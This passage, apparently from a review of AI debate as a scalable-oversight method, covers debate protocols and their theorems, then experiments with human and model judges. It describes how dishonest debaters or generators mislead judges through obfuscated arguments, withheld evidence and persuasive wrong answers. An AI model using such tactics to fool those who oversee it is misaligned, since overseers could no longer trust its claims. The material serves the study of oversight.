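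A generator could still shift every probability by an amount too small for a poll to detect. Over T steps, shifts of about 1/T each could add up to a large change in the final result. To rule this out, the theorem covers only procedures that are *K-Lipschitz*. Suppose someone replaces the oracle with another whose probability of "yes" differs by at most δ on every question. The probability that the procedure ends in "yes" must then change by less than K × δ:

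change in the final probability < K × largest change in the probability of any single judgement.

The average answer in a population meets this condition easily, because a few slightly wrong probabilities barely change it. The question of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even fails the condition, because changing one answer reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that there is little point in asking fallible people such a question.

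Under this condition, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the game and taking the majority result brings this as close to 1 as desired. The number of human judgements grows with K² and does not depend on T. However, K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves human effort only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The published proof also uses very generous constants. Even with K = 1, its formula gives about 20 million judgements to settle one dispute, so the theorem describes how the number of judgements grows and should not be used to estimate how many are needed in practice.

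Requiring a full written argument excludes many problems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a model may solve a problem with a short computation that people cannot follow, while the version people can check is too long for the model to write. For software, the generator would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Debates that split a claim and follow only one branch avoid this burden, but they are the debates in which obfuscated arguments succeed.

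### Prover-estimator debate: let the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still splits the claim but no longer requires the critic to identify the false part. The generator, called the prover, splits its claim into q subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims, which also determines a probability for each subclaim on its own. The generator then picks one subclaim and labels the critic's probability for it as too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. After d rounds, the judge compares the critic's last probability with a human judgement. The generator's reward increases with the size of the critic's error, but only if the generator identified the direction of the error correctly. The critic loses the same amount.

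Suppose a false claim needs ten subclaims to be true, and one of them is false, but neither side knows which. The critic can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which defeats the original claim without locating the flaw. The generator earns a substantial reward only if it finds a subclaim where 90% is badly wrong. It can only guess, so it will usually pick a true one, where the critic is off by just 10 percentage points. If the generator hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. A flaw that neither side can find therefore counts against the generator, not against the critic as in the original game.

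The critic could abuse this freedom by assigning a true claim a low probability and then assigning sensible probabilities to its subclaims. To guard against this, the rules compare the critic's earlier probability for the claim under discussion with the probability its new estimates imply, in every round. If the two differ, the generator can earn a reward by predicting the direction of the difference. The possible reward grows each round, so an honest generator gains more when the critic is finally caught than it lost in earlier rounds.

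This protection fails for fragile arguments. If a true claim needs 100 subclaims to be true, the critic can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but the critic has still declared the claim false. The guarantee for honest generators therefore requires the argument to be *stable*. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The 100-part claim has ρ = 100. A claim that most studies find a drug effective has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do.

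The main theorem has two parts:

- An honest generator expects a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the critic does, provided that it has a stable way to split the claim and knows the answers to all the subclaims.
- For any generator, some critic can hold the average reward to at most p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small tolerance η, where p is the share of questions the generator answers correctly. This part does not require stability.

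A generator that answers 70% of questions correctly can therefore expect at most about 70% of the reward guaranteed to an honest one. If the only available arguments are unstable, the rules reject true claims along with false ones, which makes the method less useful but does not cause it to accept errors. The generator needs only one stable way to split each claim, and training rewards it for finding one.

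The proof limits the critic's work to a small multiple of the generator's only when q, the number of subclaims, is small. The limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The tolerance η is meaningful only if it is well below 1/ρ^(d+1), and the critic's work grows with 1/η². The proof constructs the critic using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. It shows that a critic of this size exists, but not whether training would find it.

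Which critic wins depends on the generator, so the theorem uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here the generator) commits to a strategy and the other (the critic) then chooses its best response. In every such equilibrium, the generator answers all but a small share of questions correctly, though any particular answer may still be wrong. The paper recommends updating the critic several times for each generator update, so that the generator always learns against a critic that has adapted to it.

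The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and a version from July 2026 has the corrected definition used above. The three then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen.

### Let the critic reject fragile arguments

The protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, covers the same stable problems, but the critic no longer has to estimate any probabilities of truth. In each round:

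1. The generator splits its claim into q subclaims and states for each whether it is true. A rule that both sides accepted at the start must turn these answers into the answer the generator is defending.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the generator loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the next round deals with that subclaim.

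After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and the generator wins if its answer was right.

Suppose the generator has written a social-science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Both sides agree that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The generator reports that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most half of the papers really qualify, so at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers are misreported, and these are all among the two thirds the generator cites. Even with no information about which papers are misreported, a critic that checks one cited paper at random has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a misreported one.

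With 99 papers, the generator cites 66, and at least 17 of these must be misreported if its claim is false. If it cited only 50, the claim could be false with just one paper misreported. A random check might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that paper, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure. With a limit of ρ = 4, the generator loses immediately for relying on such a narrow majority, even if all 50 papers support its claim.

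The limit is based on *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the study of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. To calculate it, the critic gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if their answers were reversed. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition, and the critic picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by that total. For the 66 cited papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. For the 50 cited papers, each needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

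This choice of probabilities works for any rule, not just majorities. If the generator's conclusion is false, correcting its misreported subclaims would change the conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ, so the critic picks a misreported one with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

The critic follows the falsehood through all d rounds with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows the effect when every claim splits into 99 subclaims and the sensitivity is 4.

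| Rounds | Claims at the bottom of the full tree (99^d) | Runs per expected catch (4^d) | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 191 |
| 4 | 96,059,601 | 256 | 766 |

Each run ends in one human judgement, so at a depth of three, people make 191 judgements instead of the almost one million that a full check would need. The generator must answer all 99 subclaims in each of the three rounds, which is 297 answers per run. If the rules allowed majorities of 50 out of 99 at every level, the figure of 64 would rise to 50³ = 125,000. A higher limit on sensitivity therefore allows more arguments but requires many more runs.

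An honest generator with a sufficiently stable argument wins every run, whatever the critic does. If the answer is false, a critic that follows the rules has at least the stated chance of catching it, whatever the generator does. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best against every opponent. Li and colleagues expect training to reach a dominant-strategy equilibrium more easily than a Stackelberg equilibrium. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average. But a single run is weak evidence, because at a depth of three a false answer may survive 63 runs out of 64. The difference in average reward between honesty and lying can therefore be less than 2%.

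The method also works when a claim is split into more subclaims. For q = 99, the factor 2^(3q) in the computation required for prover-estimator debate has 90 digits. The weights can also take a lot of computation, because the number of sets to consider may double with each added subclaim. A majority vote avoids this problem because all the cited papers have the same role and get the same weight.

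### Why no protocol of this kind can do better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of questions that any protocol must ask if it treats human judgement as a black box. The bound applies to a tree of subclaims with d levels in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the claims at the bottom pose different questions. To decide correctly with probability 1 − e, the critic and the judge together must ask the oracle at least (1 − 2e) × ρ^d questions. For three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and an error rate of 5%, the bound is 0.9 × 64 = 57.6, so they must ask at least 58 questions.

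The bound holds even if the checkers' task is made easier by letting the critic and the judge work as one team, see the whole tree from the start and exchange any messages they like with the generator. The proof starts with a world in which the generator's answer is correct. If the team asks fewer than ρ^d questions there, some set of answers at the bottom of the tree would reverse the conclusion if changed, and the team is unlikely to examine any of them. If only those answers differ in a second world, the team will usually see the same evidence in both worlds and give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

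Doubly-efficient debate does not beat this bound, even though its judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, because the bound also counts each time the critic consults its own prediction of what people would say. The critic does this across the whole tree, which for 99 subclaims and three levels means almost a million predictions.

The protocol of Li and colleagues matches the bound, apart from constant factors and the extra runs needed for near certainty. No better choice of rules could extend efficient debate to more fragile arguments as long as human judgement remains a black box. Protocols that can inspect the underlying computation can do much more. A result in complexity theory shows that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient checker of anything in PSPACE, but the checker must have the computation's code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the result fails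 when the computation depends on a black box.

No one has the code for human judgement, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that these methods could be adapted to it. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgement would help, or whether a critic could exploit the generator's limited computing power. They also cite a 2026 paper by Chen, Kalai and Xi whose method needs no critic when the oracle's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, but nothing suggests that human judgements follow one.

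### Whether real arguments are stable

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* predicts stability wherever a conclusion rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and law. In the example of the 66 papers, if each answer about a paper has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most about a 20% chance of being wrong, even when errors tend to cluster because the papers used the same faulty data.

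Mathematical proofs are at the opposite extreme, since one false step is enough to ruin a proof. Their sensitivity equals the number of steps, so random checking saves no work. Splitting a proof more gradually does not help. A proof of about a million steps can be halved 20 times, with a sensitivity of only 2 at each split, but these multiply to 2^20, which is again about a million. Giving several proofs can make errors harder to find. If a conclusion stands when at least two of three 30-step derivations are correct, a false conclusion may involve only two wrong steps among 90. A random check then finds one with a probability of 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 30 for a single derivation.

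The paper on prover-estimator debate suggests requiring the mathematical parts of an argument to be proved formally in a language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. Debate would then have to deal only with the parts that depend on human judgement. The paper calls it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems divide so neatly.

There is reason to distrust fragile arguments when people have to judge the steps. If each judgement has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 judgements contains at least one error 63% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore regard the limit on sensitivity as a natural restriction. Still, some important work is fragile by nature. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce doubly-efficient debate with the example of legal contracts, in which a single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. A contract is sound only if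 every clause is sound. In software, good test coverage can support a claim that a program works even when no single test is conclusive, but a claim that the program has no security holes is false if it has even one.

Barnes and Christiano's results are also discouraging. Their physics questions had definite answers, which the debaters knew, but even the honest arguments were long, and an error at any of many points could have overturned them. However, the debaters were not trying to write stable arguments and were not rewarded for doing so. A model trained under the newer rules would be rewarded for stability and might produce more stable arguments for the same answers. The two papers that rely on stability do not measure how sensitive real arguments are to errors.

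Stability also depends on the rule that combines the subclaims. In the example of the 99 papers, the debate establishes that most of the papers are correct and support the assumption. This justifies the assumption only if a majority of papers is a reliable guide. If journals tend to reject papers that find against the assumption, the generator can report every published paper correctly and still defend a false conclusion. Li and colleagues require a combining rule that people can easily verify, which puts the judgement about whether a majority is reliable outside the debate.

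## Tests in which the debaters can read a text the judge cannot

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested debate on questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. This difference in access is called an *information gap*. The judge may reason as well as the debaters do, but depends on them to learn what happens in the story. In two early experiments, judges got a brief look at the story, and the arguments did not help them. In two later ones, the story was completely hidden from them, and debate helped, though not with every kind of debater.

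### Stories, questions and checked quotations

All four experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had contributors read each passage in full before writing or checking questions about it. People working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming is often not enough. Each question has four possible answers. The debate experiments kept only the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

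The experimenters assign one answer to each debater, who supports it with arguments and short quotations from the story. A judge without the story cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one, so software checks them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the software searches the story for the quoted words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labels the quotation verified if it finds an exact match. The experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. The label means only that the words occur in the story, so the judge relies on the opposing debater to point out when a quotation has been misinterpreted or when the rest of the story doesn't support that reading.

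*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes a debate about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a spy story, sells small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted his words to them: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is real, and the judge's confidence in this answer rose from 50% to 70%. The other debater argued that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat, and quoted later passages in which he leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and the authorities arrest two Cuban agents. The judge finished 99% confident in the scapegoat answer, which was correct. Michael and colleagues picked this example because debate worked. A judge who heard only a consultant on the same question did not reach the correct answer.

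### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to defend assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 crowd workers, three for each question. They could open the whole story for only 90 seconds, far too little time to read its roughly 5,000 words.

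Parrish and colleagues gave judges only the story on some questions, the story and both writers' quotations on others, and the story, quotations and arguments on others. They report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Across these groups, the quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which they interpret as no clear effect. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

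In this experiment, neither writer had responded to the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a counter-argument to each argument. They also kept only the 16 most accurate of 32 candidate judges and allowed five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and the payments made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure in one version and less than 75% sure in the other.

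| Payments favour answering from | Judge has the story and quotations | Judge also has arguments and counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | 74.8% correct, 17.5% wrong | 72.2% correct, 20.7% wrong |
| 75% confidence | 66.7% correct, 13.7% wrong | 64.7% correct, 13.3% wrong |

Judges abstained on the remaining questions. On the questions they did answer, the arguments made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. With so few judges, the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

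### Skilled debaters and a judge without the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely and used stronger debaters. Nineteen people at New York University acted as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debating team, and six were members of the research team. The researchers used only science-fiction stories and chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but most readers given only 45 seconds had got wrong.

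In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. A consultant, who argued alone, had twice that allowance, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in both conditions. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. At the end, the judge reported a probability for each answer and received the score

log₂ p − 0.05 × t,

where p is the probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge had asked for another round. This rule rewards judges for reporting what they really believe. It also discourages them from continuing until the debaters have quoted most of the story. The researchers repeated both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, and kept human judges throughout.

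| Condition | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quotations per round (limit 500 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Treating the sessions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 21 points for the ten-point difference. The sessions were not fully independent, because some shared a story or a question, and the researchers added consultancy and GPT-4 only partway through the project. When they allowed for differences between judges, the p-value rose to 0.049.

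For GPT-4, the same calculation gives an interval from about 15 points worse than consultancy to 11 points better. The experiment found no benefit from debate with GPT-4, but it was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the one with human debaters.

GPT-4 was a poor debater and a poor liar. It quoted much less than people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Human consultants who argued for wrong answers deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 consultants did so 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer (74%) than when it argued for the wrong one (87%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could easily spot a clumsy lie, while an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts. They also suspect that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest made it worse at lying. We can therefore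 learn little from its consultancy results about a model that has learned to mislead.

The judges' mistakes had different causes in human consultancy and human debate. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, a dishonest consultant had kept the key evidence from the judge. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Michael and colleagues expect that as models become more skilled, dishonest consultants will hide evidence more effectively and honest debaters will miss less of it. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too, and may have strategies that the human debaters in the study did not discover.

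### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with models, using copies of GPT-4-Turbo in their main test. To improve the arguments, they had each debater write 16 per turn, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and both sides wrote simultaneously. Debaters could write up to 150 words per round, and consultants up to 300.

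The researchers chose 21 human judges from a group of 30 people for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers also tested model judges.

| What the judge has | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
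| The whole story | at least 89% expected | 92.5% |

The human figure in the first row comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, and the one in the last row is an estimate based on Pang and colleagues' annotators. Debate beat consultancy both when human judges only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the debaters or the consultant (p = 0.048). The 953 judgements in the main test covered only 47 questions, so they provide less evidence than 953 judgements on different questions would. But debate also did better in each of the team's smaller human experiments that compared the two methods, and with every model judge on a set of 400 questions.

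Many of the remaining errors were specific to one session. When the researchers combined several human judges' verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether combining the verdicts corrected mistakes by the judges or by the debaters.

Khan and colleagues then examined whether making debaters more persuasive helps or harms the judge. They measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won when it argued for each answer in turn, which requires no knowledge of the ground truth. They built 20 debaters from four models by varying how many arguments each model wrote before the selection step, and by having some of them revise their arguments after criticism. A tournament gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used in chess:

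expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of debates. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. The judge was therefore right more often in debates between two copies of a more persuasive debater. With consultants, by contrast, selecting the most persuasive arguments strengthened the case for wrong answers more than for correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

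This supports the claim of Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these stories. Khan and colleagues call it weak evidence about what would happen if both sides played perfectly. Picking the best of 16 arguments optimizes them much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning would, and the debaters were models already trained to be honest. Ratings from a model judge also may not hold for human judges. Human judges reached very similar accuracy with debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, although the model judges had rated Claude about 140 points higher.

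### Why the results differ

The experiments used different comparisons, so they contradict one another less than their titles suggest.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Debate compared with | Change in accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Both sides' quotations without arguments | 2 to 5 points lower |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | Both sides' quotations without arguments | 2 to 3 points lower |
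| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | Consultancy | 10 points higher |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations only | Consultancy | 2 points lower |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | Consultancy | 10 points higher |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Quotations only | Consultancy | 22 points higher |

Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add once the judge has quotations from both sides, and found that judges did no better with arguments than with quotations alone. The later experiments measured what an opponent adds when the judge would otherwise hear only from a consultant who chooses all the quotations. Khan and colleagues also ran a version of the Parrish comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue,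 and least accurate when they could only argue. The arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer a chance to explain away the evidence.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters, and pay the arguments little attention. This would explain why arguments made so little difference in the earlier experiments, but nobody has tested it by changing only the judge's access to the story.

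Michael and colleagues also point to the length of their debates. A debater who may face another round has reason to avoid claims the opponent could refute. But the number of turns probably does not explain the whole difference. Khan and colleagues got good results with a fixed limit of three rounds, and their model judges were most accurate after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates.

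Questions from the judge do not seem to explain it either. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and model judges did worse when the debate included questions.

The debaters' skill probably matters. It is the most obvious difference between the two kinds of debate Michael and colleagues ran, and Khan and colleagues found that human judges were less accurate with weaker debaters. Part of this skill is choosing quotations. Within a family of models, stronger debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones. When human judges were wrong after a debate, the most common cause was poor use of evidence by the debater with the correct answer, which contributed to 67% of the errors.

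Judges in the earlier experiments could click on each quotation and see it in the story, so a lack of checked quotations cannot explain why those experiments failed. The later successes do seem to depend on checked quotations, though. Khan and colleagues warn that if the judge cannot verify evidence, a debater could invent a different plot in which its answer is correct.

### Evidence or exposure of bad reasoning

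A judge who has not read the story benefits from anything that reveals part of it. The experiments therefore do not show how much debate helped by exposing bad reasoning and how much by supplying evidence. If it helped mostly by supplying evidence, the results do not show that debate can catch a capable generator's error when the judge can already see the work that contains it. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators were in that position, since they could run each program themselves.

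Several findings suggest that much of the judges' accuracy came from evidence rather than argument. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when it saw no arguments, and 81% of the human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations. The questions may also suit judges who rely on quotations. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of models on long documents, took 202 questions from QuALITY and found that extracting the right paragraphs was enough to solve most of them. Michael and colleagues left out questions that need only one or two sentences of context, to avoid the easiest cases, but a few well-chosen quotations could still be enough to answer many of the others.

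In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. The amount of evidence therefore does not explain debate's advantage. An opponent has a reason to produce the passage that a dishonest consultant would leave out. A generator can mislead a judge by selecting evidence as well as by reasoning badly, and the experiments support the case for debate as a check on selective evidence.

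Michael and colleagues argue that the hidden text can stand in for knowledge that an overseer lacks. A model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so people will have to judge claims that rest on material they do not know. The comparison works well when the debaters can quote the material and the judge can understand it, as with a long case file or a large body of code. An overseer without time to read all of it is in much the same position as the judge of a QuALITY debate.

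This kind of debate works less well for knowledge that has no source to quote. Khan and colleagues note that some of a model's knowledge exists only in its parameters, where no tool can easily check it. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert who has formed an intuition from many cases and may be unable to justify it briefly. The debaters in Barnes and Christiano's physics experiments had the same difficulty. The story is also written in plain English, and both sides accept it as true. By contrast, an overseer checking an unfamiliar proof may see every line and still be unable to tell which one is wrong.

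Khan and colleagues tried debate without hidden text before they settled on QuALITY. When GPT-4 acted as both debaters and the judge, its accuracy on nine of ten question sets was lower than its best result without debate. When Claude 2, a weaker model, judged debates between GPT-4 debaters, the debates did not improve its answers. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments. They also found that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, and that debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded.

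They recommended hidden text partly because it forces the judge to rely on the debaters. This makes differences between debaters easier to measure, but the best-known positive results therefore come from a setting chosen because debate had an effect there. The failures without hidden text involved 2023 models that had not been trained to debate, so they do not show whether newer or trained debaters would help. Researchers including Kenton, Siegel and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues later ran some tests without hidden text to find out.

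## Tests in which the debaters are only more capable than the judge

In a *capability gap*, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at the task, like a person reviewing a better programmer's code. The debaters therefore can't help by quoting text the judge hasn't read. In experiments with this setup since 2024, debate has made some judges much more accurate, had no effect on others and made a few less accurate.

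### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran the first broad comparison. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debaters and consultants, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced each question to two possible answers. Three datasets had a text that only the debaters could read, as in the QuALITY experiments. In the other six, everyone had the same material. Five covered exam questions, very hard science questions, common misconceptions, logic puzzles and school maths, and the sixth used college-level questions with images.

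Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy with assigned answers, whether or not a text was hidden from the judge. When there was a hidden text, debate also beat the harder baseline of letting the judge answer alone, for every judge except Gemma 7B. On the five text-only datasets with no hidden text, whether debate beat that baseline depended on the judge.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
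|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and debate made no significant difference there (p = 0.11).

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and had little to gain. The two judges in between come closest to the situation that debate is designed for, and only one of them improved significantly. A p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it is the lowest of four. Stronger debaters raised accuracy somewhat on the hidden-text datasets and had little effect on the others.

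The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the objection. Of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, six turned on ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater could interpret in its favour. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly, and that some training in judging might help.

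### Letting the debaters choose a side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also compared the open versions of consultancy and debate, in which the model argues for the answer it would have chosen. To do so, they selected transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly.

On the tasks without hidden text, judges were about equally accurate with either method but made different errors. In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

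An invented example shows why this matters for training. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time, and the judge's verdicts are as follows:

| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 80% | 76% | 82% |
| Open debate | 80% | 40% | 76% | 89% |

The judge is right equally often with debate and consultancy, but it accepts twice as many wrong answers with consultancy. By the odds rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.125 with consultancy, compared with 2 with debate.

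### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues studied the generator-and-critic form with more recent models. The generator writes a solution, and the critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge rules on the solution. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the generator explains its solution and nobody responds. In two shorter versions, the judge reads only the solution, or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The researchers used the same solutions in all four versions, so any difference between them comes from what else the judge reads.

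The first experiments covered 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. In all five pairings, the debaters could solve more problems than the judge. The gap was about 9 to 13 percentage points on code and far larger on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added competition mathematics.

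Plain accuracy flatters a judge that accepts almost everything when most solutions are correct. The researchers therefore use *macro-F1*, the average of two scores, one for wrong answers and one for correct answers. The score for wrong answers is

F1 = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (all answers rejected + all wrong answers).

The score for correct answers has the same form, with "accepted" in place of "rejected" and "correct" in place of "wrong". Both scores range from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, 40 of the hundred answers were wrong. The judge at first rejected 38 answers, of which 32 were wrong, so F1 was 64/78 = 0.82 for the wrong answers. It was 0.89 for the correct ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.85. After the generator learned to fool the judge, the judge rejected only ten answers, of which four were wrong. Macro-F1 fell to 0.44, while accuracy fell less, from 86% to 58%.

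The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
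| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the first five pairings, debate beat consultancy by about 16 points with the Opus models and by about 14 points with both the Gemini models and the larger Qwen models. The other two pairings showed no measurable difference. The researchers calculate that they would probably have detected a gain of 3 to 5 points in those two, so a smaller gain is still possible. The estimates for the puzzles are imprecise because there were few puzzles, and the 95% interval for the Opus models' gain runs from 6 to 26 points.

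In the three pairings that improved, the false acceptance rate was 7 to 10 points lower with debate than with consultancy, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions under both. Using a second consultant instead of the critic did not give the same benefit. On code, the second consultant made no significant difference with the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller Qwen judge's macro-F1 by almost 6 points.

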